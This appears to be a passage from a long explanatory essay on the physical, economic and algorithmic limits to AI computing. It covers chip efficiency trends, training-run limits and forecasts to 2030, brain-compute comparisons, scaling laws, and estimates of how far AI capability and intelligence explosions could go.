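In four years, efficiency rose by a factor of only 1.2 to 1.6 at 16 bits, but by about 3 at 8 bits and 5 to 7 at 4 bits. At 16 bits, Rubin roughly matches a chip Meta had in 2024, which Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) lists at 2.1 × 10^12 FLOP/s per watt. NVIDIA has concentrated on low precision because it is accurate enough for many AI calculations.

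Headlines about new chips can therefore mislead in two ways. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia launches Vera Rubin NVL72 AI supercomputer at CES* reports that Rubin has 3.5 times the 4-bit training speed of the previous generation, Blackwell, but that is speed per chip, which doesn't show how much work the chip does per joule. Comparing a new chip's 4-bit speed with an old one's 16-bit speed would exaggerate the progress even more.

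### Years until each limit

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in computing, found that the efficiency of leading AI chips at 16 bits had improved by about 40 percent a year. At that rate, Rubin's successors would reach the silicon ceiling in about 17 years. A ceiling five times lower or higher would change this to 13 or 22 years. They would reach the Landauer limit in about 38 years, assuming 600 gate operations per FLOP. Counting each FLOP as one gate operation would wrongly give 57 years. If the speed of a one-kilogram chip also grew by 40 percent a year, it would reach the Margolus–Levitin bound in about 220 years.

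In a similar calculation in 2000, Lloyd put the gap between computers of the time and his ultimate laptop at about 40 orders of magnitude. He estimated that Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, would close it in about 250 years, compared with Markov's 150. A small difference in the assumed growth rate adds up to a century over more than a hundred doublings.

The larger problem is that a growth rate measured on one technology doesn't apply to the next. If Ho and colleagues are right, silicon's efficiency will stop improving after about 17 years, so the projected date for reaching the Landauer limit depends on some unknown device continuing silicon's trend without a break. The trend may already be weakening. Growth of 40 percent a year would have multiplied efficiency by 3.8 between the H100 and Rubin, but efficiency at 16 bits rose by a factor of at most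 1.6.

Total computing can also grow much faster than efficiency for a while. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, the computing used to train the largest language models has been growing fivefold each year. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* reports that the power needed for such training was doubling annually as of 2025. Combined with chip efficiency growing about 1.4 times a year, that explains growth of about 2.8 times a year. The remaining factor of 1.8 must come from other sources, such as lower precision, longer training or better utilisation, all of which have limits. For example, a company that already trains for three months can gain a factor of four by training for a year, but it would then wait a year for the result.

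### The delay in moving data between chips

A training run uses many chips, which have to exchange results constantly. *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) calculates how this exchange limits a three-month run on H100s with the methods of the time. Utilisation would begin to fall at about 10^28 FLOP, and no run could exceed about 10^31 FLOP however many chips it used.

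Two parts of training have to happen in order. A model consists of layers, and each layer needs the output of the one before. Training also handles text in batches, and the model's parameters have to change after one batch before the next can begin. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's simplified model has 100 blocks of layers and batches of 4 million tokens. The limit from delay follows in four steps:

1. The chips work on each batch in about 200 small pieces, one after another, and each piece takes six matrix multiplications. That makes 1,200 operations in sequence.
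2. Each operation takes at least 9 microseconds, about half for starting the calculation on the chip and half for sending the result to other chips. A batch therefore takes at least 10.8 milliseconds.
3. Three months has room for about 730 million batches, or 2.9 × 10^15 tokens. By a common rule, a model should have one parameter for every 20 tokens of training text, which gives 1.5 × 10^14 parameters.
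4. Training takes about 6 FLOPs per parameter per token, so the total is about 3 × 10^30 FLOP.

Beyond this point, utilisation falls, and the absolute limit in Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's fuller simulation is about 10^31. The limit grows with the square of the time available, so a six-month run could be four times as large. It also grows with the inverse square of the delay. Cutting the delay from 9 microseconds to 0.9 would allow a hundred times as much training, but they doubt that anything like present technology could go lower. Light travels only 270 metres in 0.9 microseconds, and a site with millions of chips may be larger than that.

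The lower limit, 10^28 FLOP, is set by how much data the connections can carry each second. Dividing the work among more chips gives each one a smaller block of the model's parameters. Halving the block's width and height quarters the arithmetic but only halves the data the chip has to exchange, so below a certain block size the chip spends most of its time waiting for data. Adding chips beyond this point still increases the total work done, but by less per chip. If utilisation falls with the cube root of the number of chips, eight times as many chips do four times as much work, whereas extra chips add nothing once delay is the limit.

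Faster connections raise the lower limit. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimated that the best equipment available in 2024 could bring it to about 10^30 FLOP. Rubin uses such connections within groups of 72 chips, where each chip gets 3 terabytes a second, against 0.45 on the wider network. Larger batches would also raise the limits. The researchers assumed that the largest useful batch grows slowly, with the sixth root of the training computation. Other published results suggest the cube root, and the most favourable assumptions would raise the limits by about three orders of magnitude.

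When the paper was written, the largest training run had used about 10^26 FLOP. At fivefold growth a year, runs would reach 10^28 in late 2027 and 10^31 in early 2032, over a decade before chips reached the silicon ceiling. But these limits apply to a single run that updates one set of parameters after every batch. Reinforcement learning trains a model by letting it attempt tasks and rewarding success. Many copies can work separately for much of the time, so they exchange less data.

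### Power, chips and money up to 2030

In August 2024, Epoch AI forecast that a training run of about 2 × 10^29 FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030, roughly 10,000 times the computation used to train OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023. Epoch AI expected electricity to be the tightest limit, followed by chip production at about 9 × 10^29 FLOP. Delays between chips would limit only much larger runs.

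Growth since then has been slightly faster than the fourfold yearly increase the forecast assumed. The growth rate is an estimate, because companies rarely publish the size of their largest runs. The forecast run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would need 2.5 × 10^22 FLOP/s to finish in three months. Based on Rubin's specifications, that would take roughly 7.2 million Rubin chips and 18 gigawatts, assuming 8-bit numbers and 20 percent utilisation. If efficiency improved by 40 percent a year until 2030, the run would take 4.7 gigawatts.

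That much power looks attainable. Epoch AI reports that the record for power capacity at a single AI data center has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. A one-gigawatt site growing at that rate would pass 4.7 gigawatts in under two years. That growth can't last much beyond 2030, though. If it continued for just under ten years, a single site would need as much electricity as the world generates today.

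The number of chips is more daunting. 7.2 million is about 260 times the 27,500 Rubin chips that NVIDIA says a national AI project in Japan will use. Each chip also needs 288 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, which is stacked beside the processor. A new chip design is of little use if factories can't make enough of this memory or make it run fast enough. When NVIDIA announced Rubin, Tom's Hardware reported a memory speed of 22 terabytes a second, but NVIDIA's current specification lists 19.2.

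Total chip production is also growing more slowly than the largest runs. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year. If the largest run grows fivefold a year, its share of the total doubles every year. A run that used 2 percent of the world's AI computing power would need all of it in under six years. The largest runs must therefore slow to the pace of chip production within a few years, unless production speeds up.

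Most of the cost is hardware. Ho and colleagues priced an H100 at $30,000 in 2023 and its electricity over five years at about $3,000. At that price per watt, the chips for a 4.7-gigawatt run would cost about $200 billion, while three months of electricity at 10 cents a kilowatt-hour would cost about $1 billion. An AI company could easily afford that electricity but might struggle to get enough of it.

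Rising investment has paid for much of the growth so far. If spending on AI hardware grows 2.5-fold a year, as in the forecast by Genewein and colleagues, it will rise almost a hundredfold in five more years, and a company that now spends $100 billion a year would need to spend nearly $10 trillion. Genewein and colleagues think progress could continue without major obstacles until at least 2030, but they consider it equally possible that the present approach will reach its natural limits by then.

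These figures make the forecast of 2 × 10^29 FLOP by 2030 look possible but expensive. Power is still a serious constraint, as Epoch AI expected, but the cost and number of chips look at least as restrictive. A company could reduce both by raising utilisation, since the same run would need half as many chips at 40 percent as at 20 percent.

### Whether hardware gains are nearly spent

In *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, published in December 2025, Tim Dettmers, a researcher known for running AI models at low precision, argues that this growth is about to end. He writes that graphics processors (GPUs), the chips used for most AI, stopped improving in performance per cost around 2018, and that later gains came from features designers can add only once, such as special circuits for multiplying matrices, high-bandwidth memory, and the steps from 16-bit to 8-bit to 4-bit numbers. In his view, going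 below 4 bits would only trade memory use against speed. He expects improvements in how racks of chips work together to run out in 2026 or 2027.

His physical argument concerns memory. Smaller transistors make arithmetic more efficient, but data still has to travel across the chip, and a larger memory is slower because parts of it are farther away. Chipmakers could easily add more arithmetic units, but memory couldn't supply them with data fast enough. At full 4-bit speed, Rubin does about 900 FLOPs in the time it takes to fetch one number from memory. When a model writes text for a single user, it does about two FLOPs with each parameter it fetches, so the chip is almost idle. To keep it busy, an operator has to serve about 450 users at once.

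Dettmers also argues that steady progress in AI needs exponentially growing resources. The cost stayed manageable while chips improved exponentially, he says, but they no longer do, so companies have to pay for the growth themselves. He expected that growth to last one or perhaps two more years.

Dan Fu, who leads work on low-level chip software at Together AI, replied a week later. According to the summary in Together AI's *Research POV* (2025), he accepts that the physical constraints are real but argues that current systems are far from reaching them. Leading training runs often use only about 20 percent of their chips' rated speed, and chips running finished models often use less than 10 percent. Better software and 4-bit training could recover some of the unused speed. He adds that current models reflect old hardware, because companies had not yet trained any on clusters of more than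 100,000 of the latest chips.

At 16 bits, efficiency rose by at most 60 percent in four years, which supports Dettmers. The threefold gain at 8 bits counts against his broader claim that GPUs no longer improve meaningfully. That gain didn't come from lowering the precision, because both the H100 and Rubin have 8-bit circuits. NVIDIA also claims that Rubin systems produce up to ten times as many tokens per megawatt as the previous generation. This is a seller's figure for one model, but it suggests that connections, memory and software still contribute a good deal to efficiency.

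Fu's headroom is real but limited. Raising utilisation from 20 to 100 percent would give a fivefold gain, equal to one year of growth at the present rate, but no large system gets close to 100 percent. Some of the unused speed can't be recovered, because the chips are waiting for data. Moving from 8-bit to 4-bit training would double Rubin's speed. A company can make either gain only once, as with the features on Dettmers's list. Fu and Dettmers debated on a podcast in January 2026. According to the outline in PodRocket's *The End of GPU Scaling?*, they came to agree that AI's impact depends on how useful it is and how widely people adopt it.

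The first of Dettmers's two years has passed, and the computing used for the largest runs was still growing fivefold a year in November 2026. That growth came partly from buying more chips, so it doesn't show whether the chips themselves are still improving. The next generation will be a better test, because its designers can't expect another easy gain from lower precision. If the 40 percent trend holds at 4 bits, chips in 2028 will do about twice as many FLOPs per joule as Rubin, but if Dettmers is right, they will do only slightly more.

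## Turning computing power into an estimate of capability

A training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP may be possible by 2030, but we can't tell from that number what the trained machine could do, because two programs can use the same amount of computing and achieve very different things. A chess player usually has about 35 legal moves, so a program that tries every move and looks six moves ahead examines 35^6, or 1.8 billion, positions. If it tries the strongest replies first and skips lines that can't change its choice, it can get the same answer from about 86,000 positions. Genewein and colleagues point out that just adding computing power to a brute-force search fails on nearly all realistic problems, and that breakthroughs have come from more efficient searching.

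A limit on the number of operations a computer can perform can be used to rule out a task only if the fewest operations the task needs is known, and for most tasks it isn't. Forecasters therefore make rougher estimates by comparing computers with the brain, extrapolating from past training runs, or counting better algorithms as extra computing power.

### Comparing a computer with the brain

Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, consulted more than 30 experts. He concluded that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to perform tasks as well as the brain, given the right software. He finds a range of 10^13 to 10^17 plausible, and thinks there is less than a 10 percent chance that the job needs more than 10^21. The range comes from three rough numbers:

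1. The brain has about 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, the junctions where one nerve cell signals to another.
2. On average, each synapse passes between 0.1 and 1 signals a second, which makes 10^13 to 10^15 signals a second in all.
3. Modelling the effect of one signal takes perhaps 1 to 100 FLOPs.

The third number is the weakest, because nobody knows how much of the detailed chemistry in a nerve cell affects what a person can do. Carlsmith checked the result in other ways. One was to scale up from a part of the brain that computers can already imitate, such as the retina, but he gives this less weight because the retina may not be typical. Another started from the brain's power use of about 20 watts, which at body temperature can erase at most 7 × 10^21 bits a second. If every FLOP in an equivalent program corresponds to at least one erased bit in the brain, 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s must be enough, though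 he doesn't consider this argument conclusive.

All these figures assume that suitable software exists, and no one has tested them directly. Computers in the plausible range were already on sale in 2020, and a single Rubin chip now exceeds 10^15 FLOP/s. If the estimate is right, arithmetic speed is no longer the main obstacle. Memory is harder to supply. At one byte per synapse, 10^14 synapses would fill the memory of about 350 Rubin chips. Carlsmith mentions a brain simulation by Eugene Izhikevich that would have needed 10,000 terabytes to store its connection strengths. Izhikevich didn't have that much memory, so the program recomputed the simulated brain's wiring at every time step.

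Running a system also takes far less computation than training it. One image-recognition network uses about 10^10 FLOP to classify a picture but took about 10^19 to train. To estimate the computation involved in human learning, forecasters often multiply the brain's estimated 10^15 FLOP/s by a billion seconds (about 32 years), which gives 10^24 FLOP. By 2024, the largest AI training run had used a hundred times as much. Some people object that evolution did part of the brain's training, and counting that would make the human figure much larger.

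### Extrapolating from past training runs

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to experiments, that relates a model's performance to its size and training. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained over 400 language models and found that

loss = 1.69 + 406/N^0.34 + 411/D^0.28,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens of training text. The loss measures how badly the model predicts the next token. A loss of 1.94 leaves it as uncertain as a choice between e^1.94, or 6.9, equally likely tokens.

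| Parameters | Tokens | Training FLOP | Loss | Equally likely tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 × 10^10 | 1.4 × 10^12 | 6 × 10^23 | 1.94 | 6.9 |
| 7 × 10^11 | 1.4 × 10^13 | 6 × 10^25 | 1.81 | 6.1 |
| 7 × 10^12 | 1.4 × 10^14 | 6 × 10^27 | 1.75 | 5.8 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | Unlimited | 1.69 | 5.4 |

Each hundredfold increase in computing halves the distance to the floor of 1.69. Applying the law at larger sizes assumes that the same pattern continues and that enough text exists. Hoffmann's largest models had about 16 billion parameters, so the third row is an extrapolation of more than 400-fold. Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues refitted the data in 2024 and put the floor at 1.82. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that high-quality text will run out later this decade, though models may be able to generate useful training data themselves.

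A bigger problem is that the formula predicts loss rather than capability. We cannot tell from it whether a model with a loss of 1.75 could manage a factory. According to Genewein and colleagues, scaling laws have predicted results well over a limited range, but simple ones sometimes break down. They think that if computing grows exponentially, capability could grow exponentially too, in proportion to computing. It could also rise only steadily, by a fixed amount for every tenfold increase in computing, or at a rate somewhere in between.

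The estimate also depends on how researchers measure capability. METR, a research group that tests AI systems, reports a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. An AI agent with a 6.7 percent chance of a fatal mistake in each hour's worth of work has a time horizon of 10 hours. Cutting that chance to 0.067 percent raises the horizon to about 1,000 hours, even if the agent has only become more careful. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) warns that this measure can go to infinity without other measures of intelligence doing so. It also argues that, without strong assumptions, growth over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out that an intelligence explosion is under way.

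### Counting better algorithms as extra computing

Algorithmic efficiency is easier to measure, because researchers can hold performance fixed. The threefold yearly gain in the forecast by Genewein and colleagues matches the yearly fall in the computing needed to equal AlexNet, a leading image-recognition program of 2012. They also cite a newer estimate of sixfold a year for modern AI models. Over ten years, threefold growth gives a factor of 59,000 and sixfold growth gives 60 million, about a thousand times as much.

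Forecasts of effective compute treat a tenfold saving as equivalent to ten times as much hardware. That is reasonable for tasks machines can already do. Genewein and colleagues calculate that if the computing cost of a task falls fourfold a year, one that costs $1 billion today will cost about $250,000 in six years and about $1,000 in ten. But researchers can only measure these savings on performance that some system has already reached, so applying them to tasks no machine can yet do is an extrapolation.

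Several forecasts combine these conversions. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) describes how the researcher Ajeya Cotra used the brain to estimate the computing power needed to train a human-level AI, counted algorithmic progress as extra computing power, and got a median date of 2050. Later models used her method to estimate the training requirement but also accounted for AI speeding up its own development. The uncertainty about the brain carries over into any such forecast. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, the four orders of magnitude in Carlsmith's range can shift the date by four years, and slower growth shifts it by more.

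### Forethought's estimate of the room left

Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) uses effective compute to estimate how much progress is possible in total. Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, gives these figures:

| Source of progress | Room left, in orders of magnitude |
|---|---|
| Software | About 12 |
| Chip technology | About 6 |
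| Chip production, using energy captured on Earth | About 5 |
| Chip production, using the Sun's full output | About 14 |

The gains multiply, so their orders of magnitude add. Software and chip technology together give 18 orders of magnitude, and all three sources give 23 on Earth or 32 with the whole Sun. Forethought calls the work behind these figures a rough research note and says it is "less confident in its methods and conclusions". The figures leave out regulation and other human constraints, and progress could slow long before reaching these totals.

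**Software.** Forethought guessed that GPT-6, then a future model, would take 10^29 FLOP to train. A human lifetime of learning takes about 10^24 FLOP. If both made equally good use of each operation, the brain would learn with 10^5 times less computing. Forethought then added 4 to 10 orders of magnitude for improving on the brain, because people spend little of their lives in focused study, their learning material could be better, and evolution had to work within biological constraints. The total is 9 to 15 orders of magnitude, with a midpoint of 12.

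OpenAI released a model called GPT-6 in September 2026. If the largest training runs have kept growing fivefold a year since 2024, training it probably took closer to 10^27 FLOP than 10^29. Using 10^27 would remove two of the 12 orders of magnitude.

**Chip technology.** Forethought assumed 10 erasures for each 8-bit FLOP. At the Landauer limit, that allows 3 × 10^19 FLOPs per joule, about 6.5 orders of magnitude more than its figure of 10^13 for current chips. Conventional silicon can achieve only about two of those 6.5 orders of magnitude. The figure of 10 erasures also assumes an almost perfect multiplier. At 300 gate operations per FLOP, the total gain would be 1.5 orders of magnitude smaller. Reversible computing could make the gain larger.

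**Chip production.** Forethought suggests that AI chips' share of the world's electricity, which was 0.1 to 0.3 percent when it wrote, could rise a hundredfold. Solar power on Earth could supply about 3,000 times as much energy as people use now, which would bring the total increase in energy for AI chips to a factor of about 300,000. Using the Sun's full output would multiply that by another billion.

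The last step is the most certain part of the estimate because the Sun's output is well known. The figure for the Earth is less realistic. Three thousand times present energy use is about 6 × 10^16 watts, a third of the sunlight that reaches the planet. Panels that are 20 percent efficient couldn't generate that much even if they covered the entire surface. Limiting the warming from waste heat to one degree would allow only about 80 times present use, which removes 1.5 of the 5 orders of magnitude.

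### Why estimates of software headroom differ

The software figure is the least certain, because no physical law sets it. The low end comes from assuming that no program can learn more efficiently than the brain. The next table also shows how much the answer depends on the brain's computing power, which Forethought treats as known in its range of 9 to 15. All the rows are based on the assumption that a human-level AI takes 10^29 FLOP to train.

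| Assumption about the brain | Gap to the brain | Room beyond the brain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^15 FLOP/s, and the brain is the limit | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 10^17 FLOP/s, little room beyond it | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| 10^15 FLOP/s, Forethought's midpoint | 5 | 7 | 12 |
| 10^13 FLOP/s, much room beyond it | 7 | 10 | 17 |

Estimates of the room for improvement beyond the human brain are mostly informed guesswork. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* deals with the same limits, and its author explained in a comment that the figures came from interviewing people about possible improvements, asking them to guess the gains, and having others review the results. The author agreed that the real uncertainty is much wider than the model's range, and that a fairer range would give more weight to very large explosions.

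Estimates of how fast AI could progress also differ widely. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill put the maximum pace at about 100 times that of recent years. In a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, AI speeds up research a million-fold. If software efficiency normally triples each year, a gain of 12 orders of magnitude would take 25 years at the normal pace, three months at 100 times that pace, and 13 minutes at a million times.

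Thirteen minutes is too short for even one large training run, so the two figures probably measure different things. Kokotajlo's group has defined a speed-up relative to what people would achieve without AI from the same starting point. Unaided people would progress more and more slowly as the remaining improvements got harder, so a million-fold speed-up could correspond to a much smaller increase over today's pace. Any remaining difference probably comes from different views of how much slow experiments would hold research back.

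### Faster thinking and greater intelligence

In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter (2012) argues that an explosion in computing speed need not be an explosion in intelligence. He imagines a simulated world inhabited by intelligent programs. If extra computing power speeds up the programs and their surroundings equally, the programs notice no change, except that the world outside seems to slow down. If it speeds up only the programs, they have longer to think about each observation and should make better decisions, though there may be a limit to how much anyone can learn from a few observations. If it adds programs, no individual becomes more intelligent, though the society might.

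*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) reports a similar objection from the computer scientist Toby Walsh, that a dog will never beat a decent human player at chess, however fast it thinks. This is true of dogs, which can't rewrite their own brains, but a self-learning computer can use the extra time to search for a better program. AlphaZero did something like this when it turned millions of practice games into a better way of judging positions. How much intelligence a machine can gain this way depends on how hard the better programs are to find.

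Speed matters even without greater intelligence. A machine that thinks like a person but a thousand times faster would do about four years of human work in an eight-hour day. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* notes that AI research could become dangerously fast even if the speed-up were only linear.

Hutter also asks whether intelligence has an upper limit, as skill at a board game does. Suppose perfect chess scores 1, and a program's score rises from 0.9 to 0.99 and then 0.999. Its intelligence would rise from 10 to 100 to 1,000 if measured as 1/(1 − score), and would be infinite at perfect play. Hutter finds the original scale more natural, because a score of 0.999 is only slightly worse than perfect, but he adds that a tiny advantage might determine who survives in a competitive world.

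AIXI sets a similar upper limit on Hutter's general measure of intelligence, but nobody knows where people stand on that scale. Hutter doubts that we are near the top, though he can't rule it out. People are more intelligent than dogs without being faster, and he sees no good reason to think that something else couldn't be more intelligent than people in the same way.

### How far expertise and prediction could go

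In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, Sotala approaches the same question through research on human experts. Experts rarely compare every option and instead recognise a familiar kind of situation and know what to expect. In one case, a fire officer noticed that a kitchen fire barely reacted to water and that the room was too hot and too quiet. He ordered his crew out just before the floor collapsed into a burning basement that he hadn't known about.

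People develop this skill only where events follow stable patterns and feedback is quick and clear. Weather forecasters and chess masters become very good, while stockbrokers and clinical psychologists often improve little with experience. The same should apply to a self-learning computer. It could notice patterns that people miss, but more computing power would not supply missing feedback.

Sotala's main evidence that people are not near the limit comes from Philip Tetlock's forecasting tournament, in which volunteers estimated the chances of political events. On a scale where 0 is perfect and guessing scores 0.5, the best volunteers, known as superforecasters, scored 0.25 in the first year, against 0.37 for other participants, and 0.07 in the second. A forecaster who always gave the correct answer a probability of 57 percent would score 0.37, and one who always gave it 81 percent would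 score 0.07. Superforecasters also predicted events 300 days away better than the other participants predicted events 100 days away.

These forecasters had no special expertise in most of the subjects, so typical human accuracy is clearly not the limit. A machine could also investigate many parts of a question at once. But accuracy falls towards chance for political events three to five years away. The tournament therefore supports Sotala's conclusion that AI could predict substantially better than people over months, but it gives little reason to expect good political forecasts over decades.

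### What more computing does not buy

Genewein and colleagues list six kinds of limit that would apply even to a superintelligence. The right-hand column below adds what extra computing power can do about each.

| Limit | What it restricts | What extra computing can do |
|---|---|---|
| Physics | Speed, memory and energy use | Help to design machines closer to the bounds |
| Logic | Questions that no program can always answer | Settle more individual cases |
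| Complexity | Exact answers to hard problems | Handle larger cases and find better approximations |
| Real time | Experiments on living things, economies and other complex systems | Replace some experiments with simulations |
| Physical manipulation | How fast anyone can build things, and at what cost | Improve the design and the plan |
| Ignorance | Facts that nobody has measured precisely enough | Use existing data better and choose better measurements |

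They warn that the halting problem doesn't easily show whether a concrete feat is possible, and this warning applies to the whole list. The list gives no numbers for any feat, so someone still has to work out what each feat requires.

Suppose a project needs four years of thinking and six years of waiting for experimental results. Thinking ten times faster cuts the total from 10 years to 6.4, and thinking a thousand times faster cuts it to six years plus a day and a half. The machine can finish in under six years only if it needs fewer experiments or runs them at the same time.

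Construction may be less of an obstacle than it looks. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) describes a design by Damon Binder for a simple solar power system that robots could build. He finds it could double in size within weeks. If each doubling took four weeks, energy supply could grow 3,000-fold in under a year. This assumes abundant robot labour, which doesn't exist yet.

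Epoch AI argues that people have thought hard about how capable AI might become but not about how difficult particular technologies are to develop. It recommends defining one technology precisely, stating what the AI can do, and then estimating the time and resources needed. This kind of analysis has worked before. In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky derived an equation showing that liquid fuel could take a rocket into space. With an exhaust speed of 4.4 kilometres a second, a rocket can escape the Earth's gravity if it weighs 13 times as much with fuel as without. At one kilometre a second, about what gunpowder gives, it would have to weigh over 70,000 times as much. Epoch AI concedes that it chose examples in which the analysis succeeded.

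### Three estimates with the same steps

The same five steps work for very different feats:

1. Define success.
2. List the facts that the machine needs but doesn't have.
3. Divide the number of operations by the machine's speed.
4. Estimate the time for experiments, measurements and construction.
5. Find which of these would hold the project up longest.

The table assumes a machine that does 10^22 FLOP/s, roughly the speed needed for the largest training runs forecast for 2030.

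| Feat | Missing facts | Computing time | Time for experiments or measurements | Limit that binds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect chess | None | 3,000 to 10^18 years | None | Computational difficulty |
| A drug that reduces deaths from a disease | Its effects on patients | 17 minutes | More than two years | Real time |
| A copy of one person's mind | The state of that person's brain | Faster than real time | A million years for one microscope | Missing observations |

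**Perfect chess.** Chess has about 5 × 10^44 legal positions. Examining them all, at 1,000 operations each, would take about 10^18 years, but a clever search could skip most of them. Checkers has 5 × 10^20 positions, yet solving it took only about 10^14 calculations. If the exponent shrank by the same proportion for chess, 10^30 positions would be enough. Examining those would take about 3,000 years, though a better method may exist.

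Hutter suggests that the universe might contain enough matter for a perfect chess player but probably not for a perfect Go player. Even a complete table of chess results would need only about 10^45 bits, which at one bit per atom would take less than a thousandth of the Moon's mass in silicon. Go has about 10^170 positions, so no machine could list them all. Programs already beat the best human players at both games without playing perfectly.

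The machine would take 17 minutes to screen 10^10 molecules for a new drug if it spent 10^15 FLOP on each. Doctors would then need to follow two groups of about 3,200 patients for two years to detect reliably that the best candidate reduces deaths over that period from 10 to 8 percent. Finding the patients and testing safety first would add more time.

Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine shows how large the difference can be. The company and US government scientists settled its design on 13 January 2020, days after other researchers published the virus's genome, and US regulators authorised it on 18 December. About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials fail, so better computing could still save years by choosing drugs that are more likely to work. A reliable early sign of benefit, such as a change in the blood after three months, would also shorten trials, but researchers have to establish that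 it predicts survival.

If 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to match human abilities, the machine could run ten million human-level minds at once. A faithful copy of one person's mind might need far more, but even at 10^21 FLOP/s each, the machine could run ten copies.

The computer lacks a description of the person's brain. In 2024 researchers at Harvard and Google published a map of one cubic millimetre of human brain tissue. The imaging took nearly a year and produced 1.4 million gigabytes of data. A whole brain is about 1.2 million times larger. Ten thousand microscopes, each a hundred times faster, could image it in about a year, so imaging speed is an engineering limit that better instruments could remove. However, the images show which cells connect but not how strongly each connection acts. A simulation cannot supply a particular person's memories if nobody has measured what stores them.
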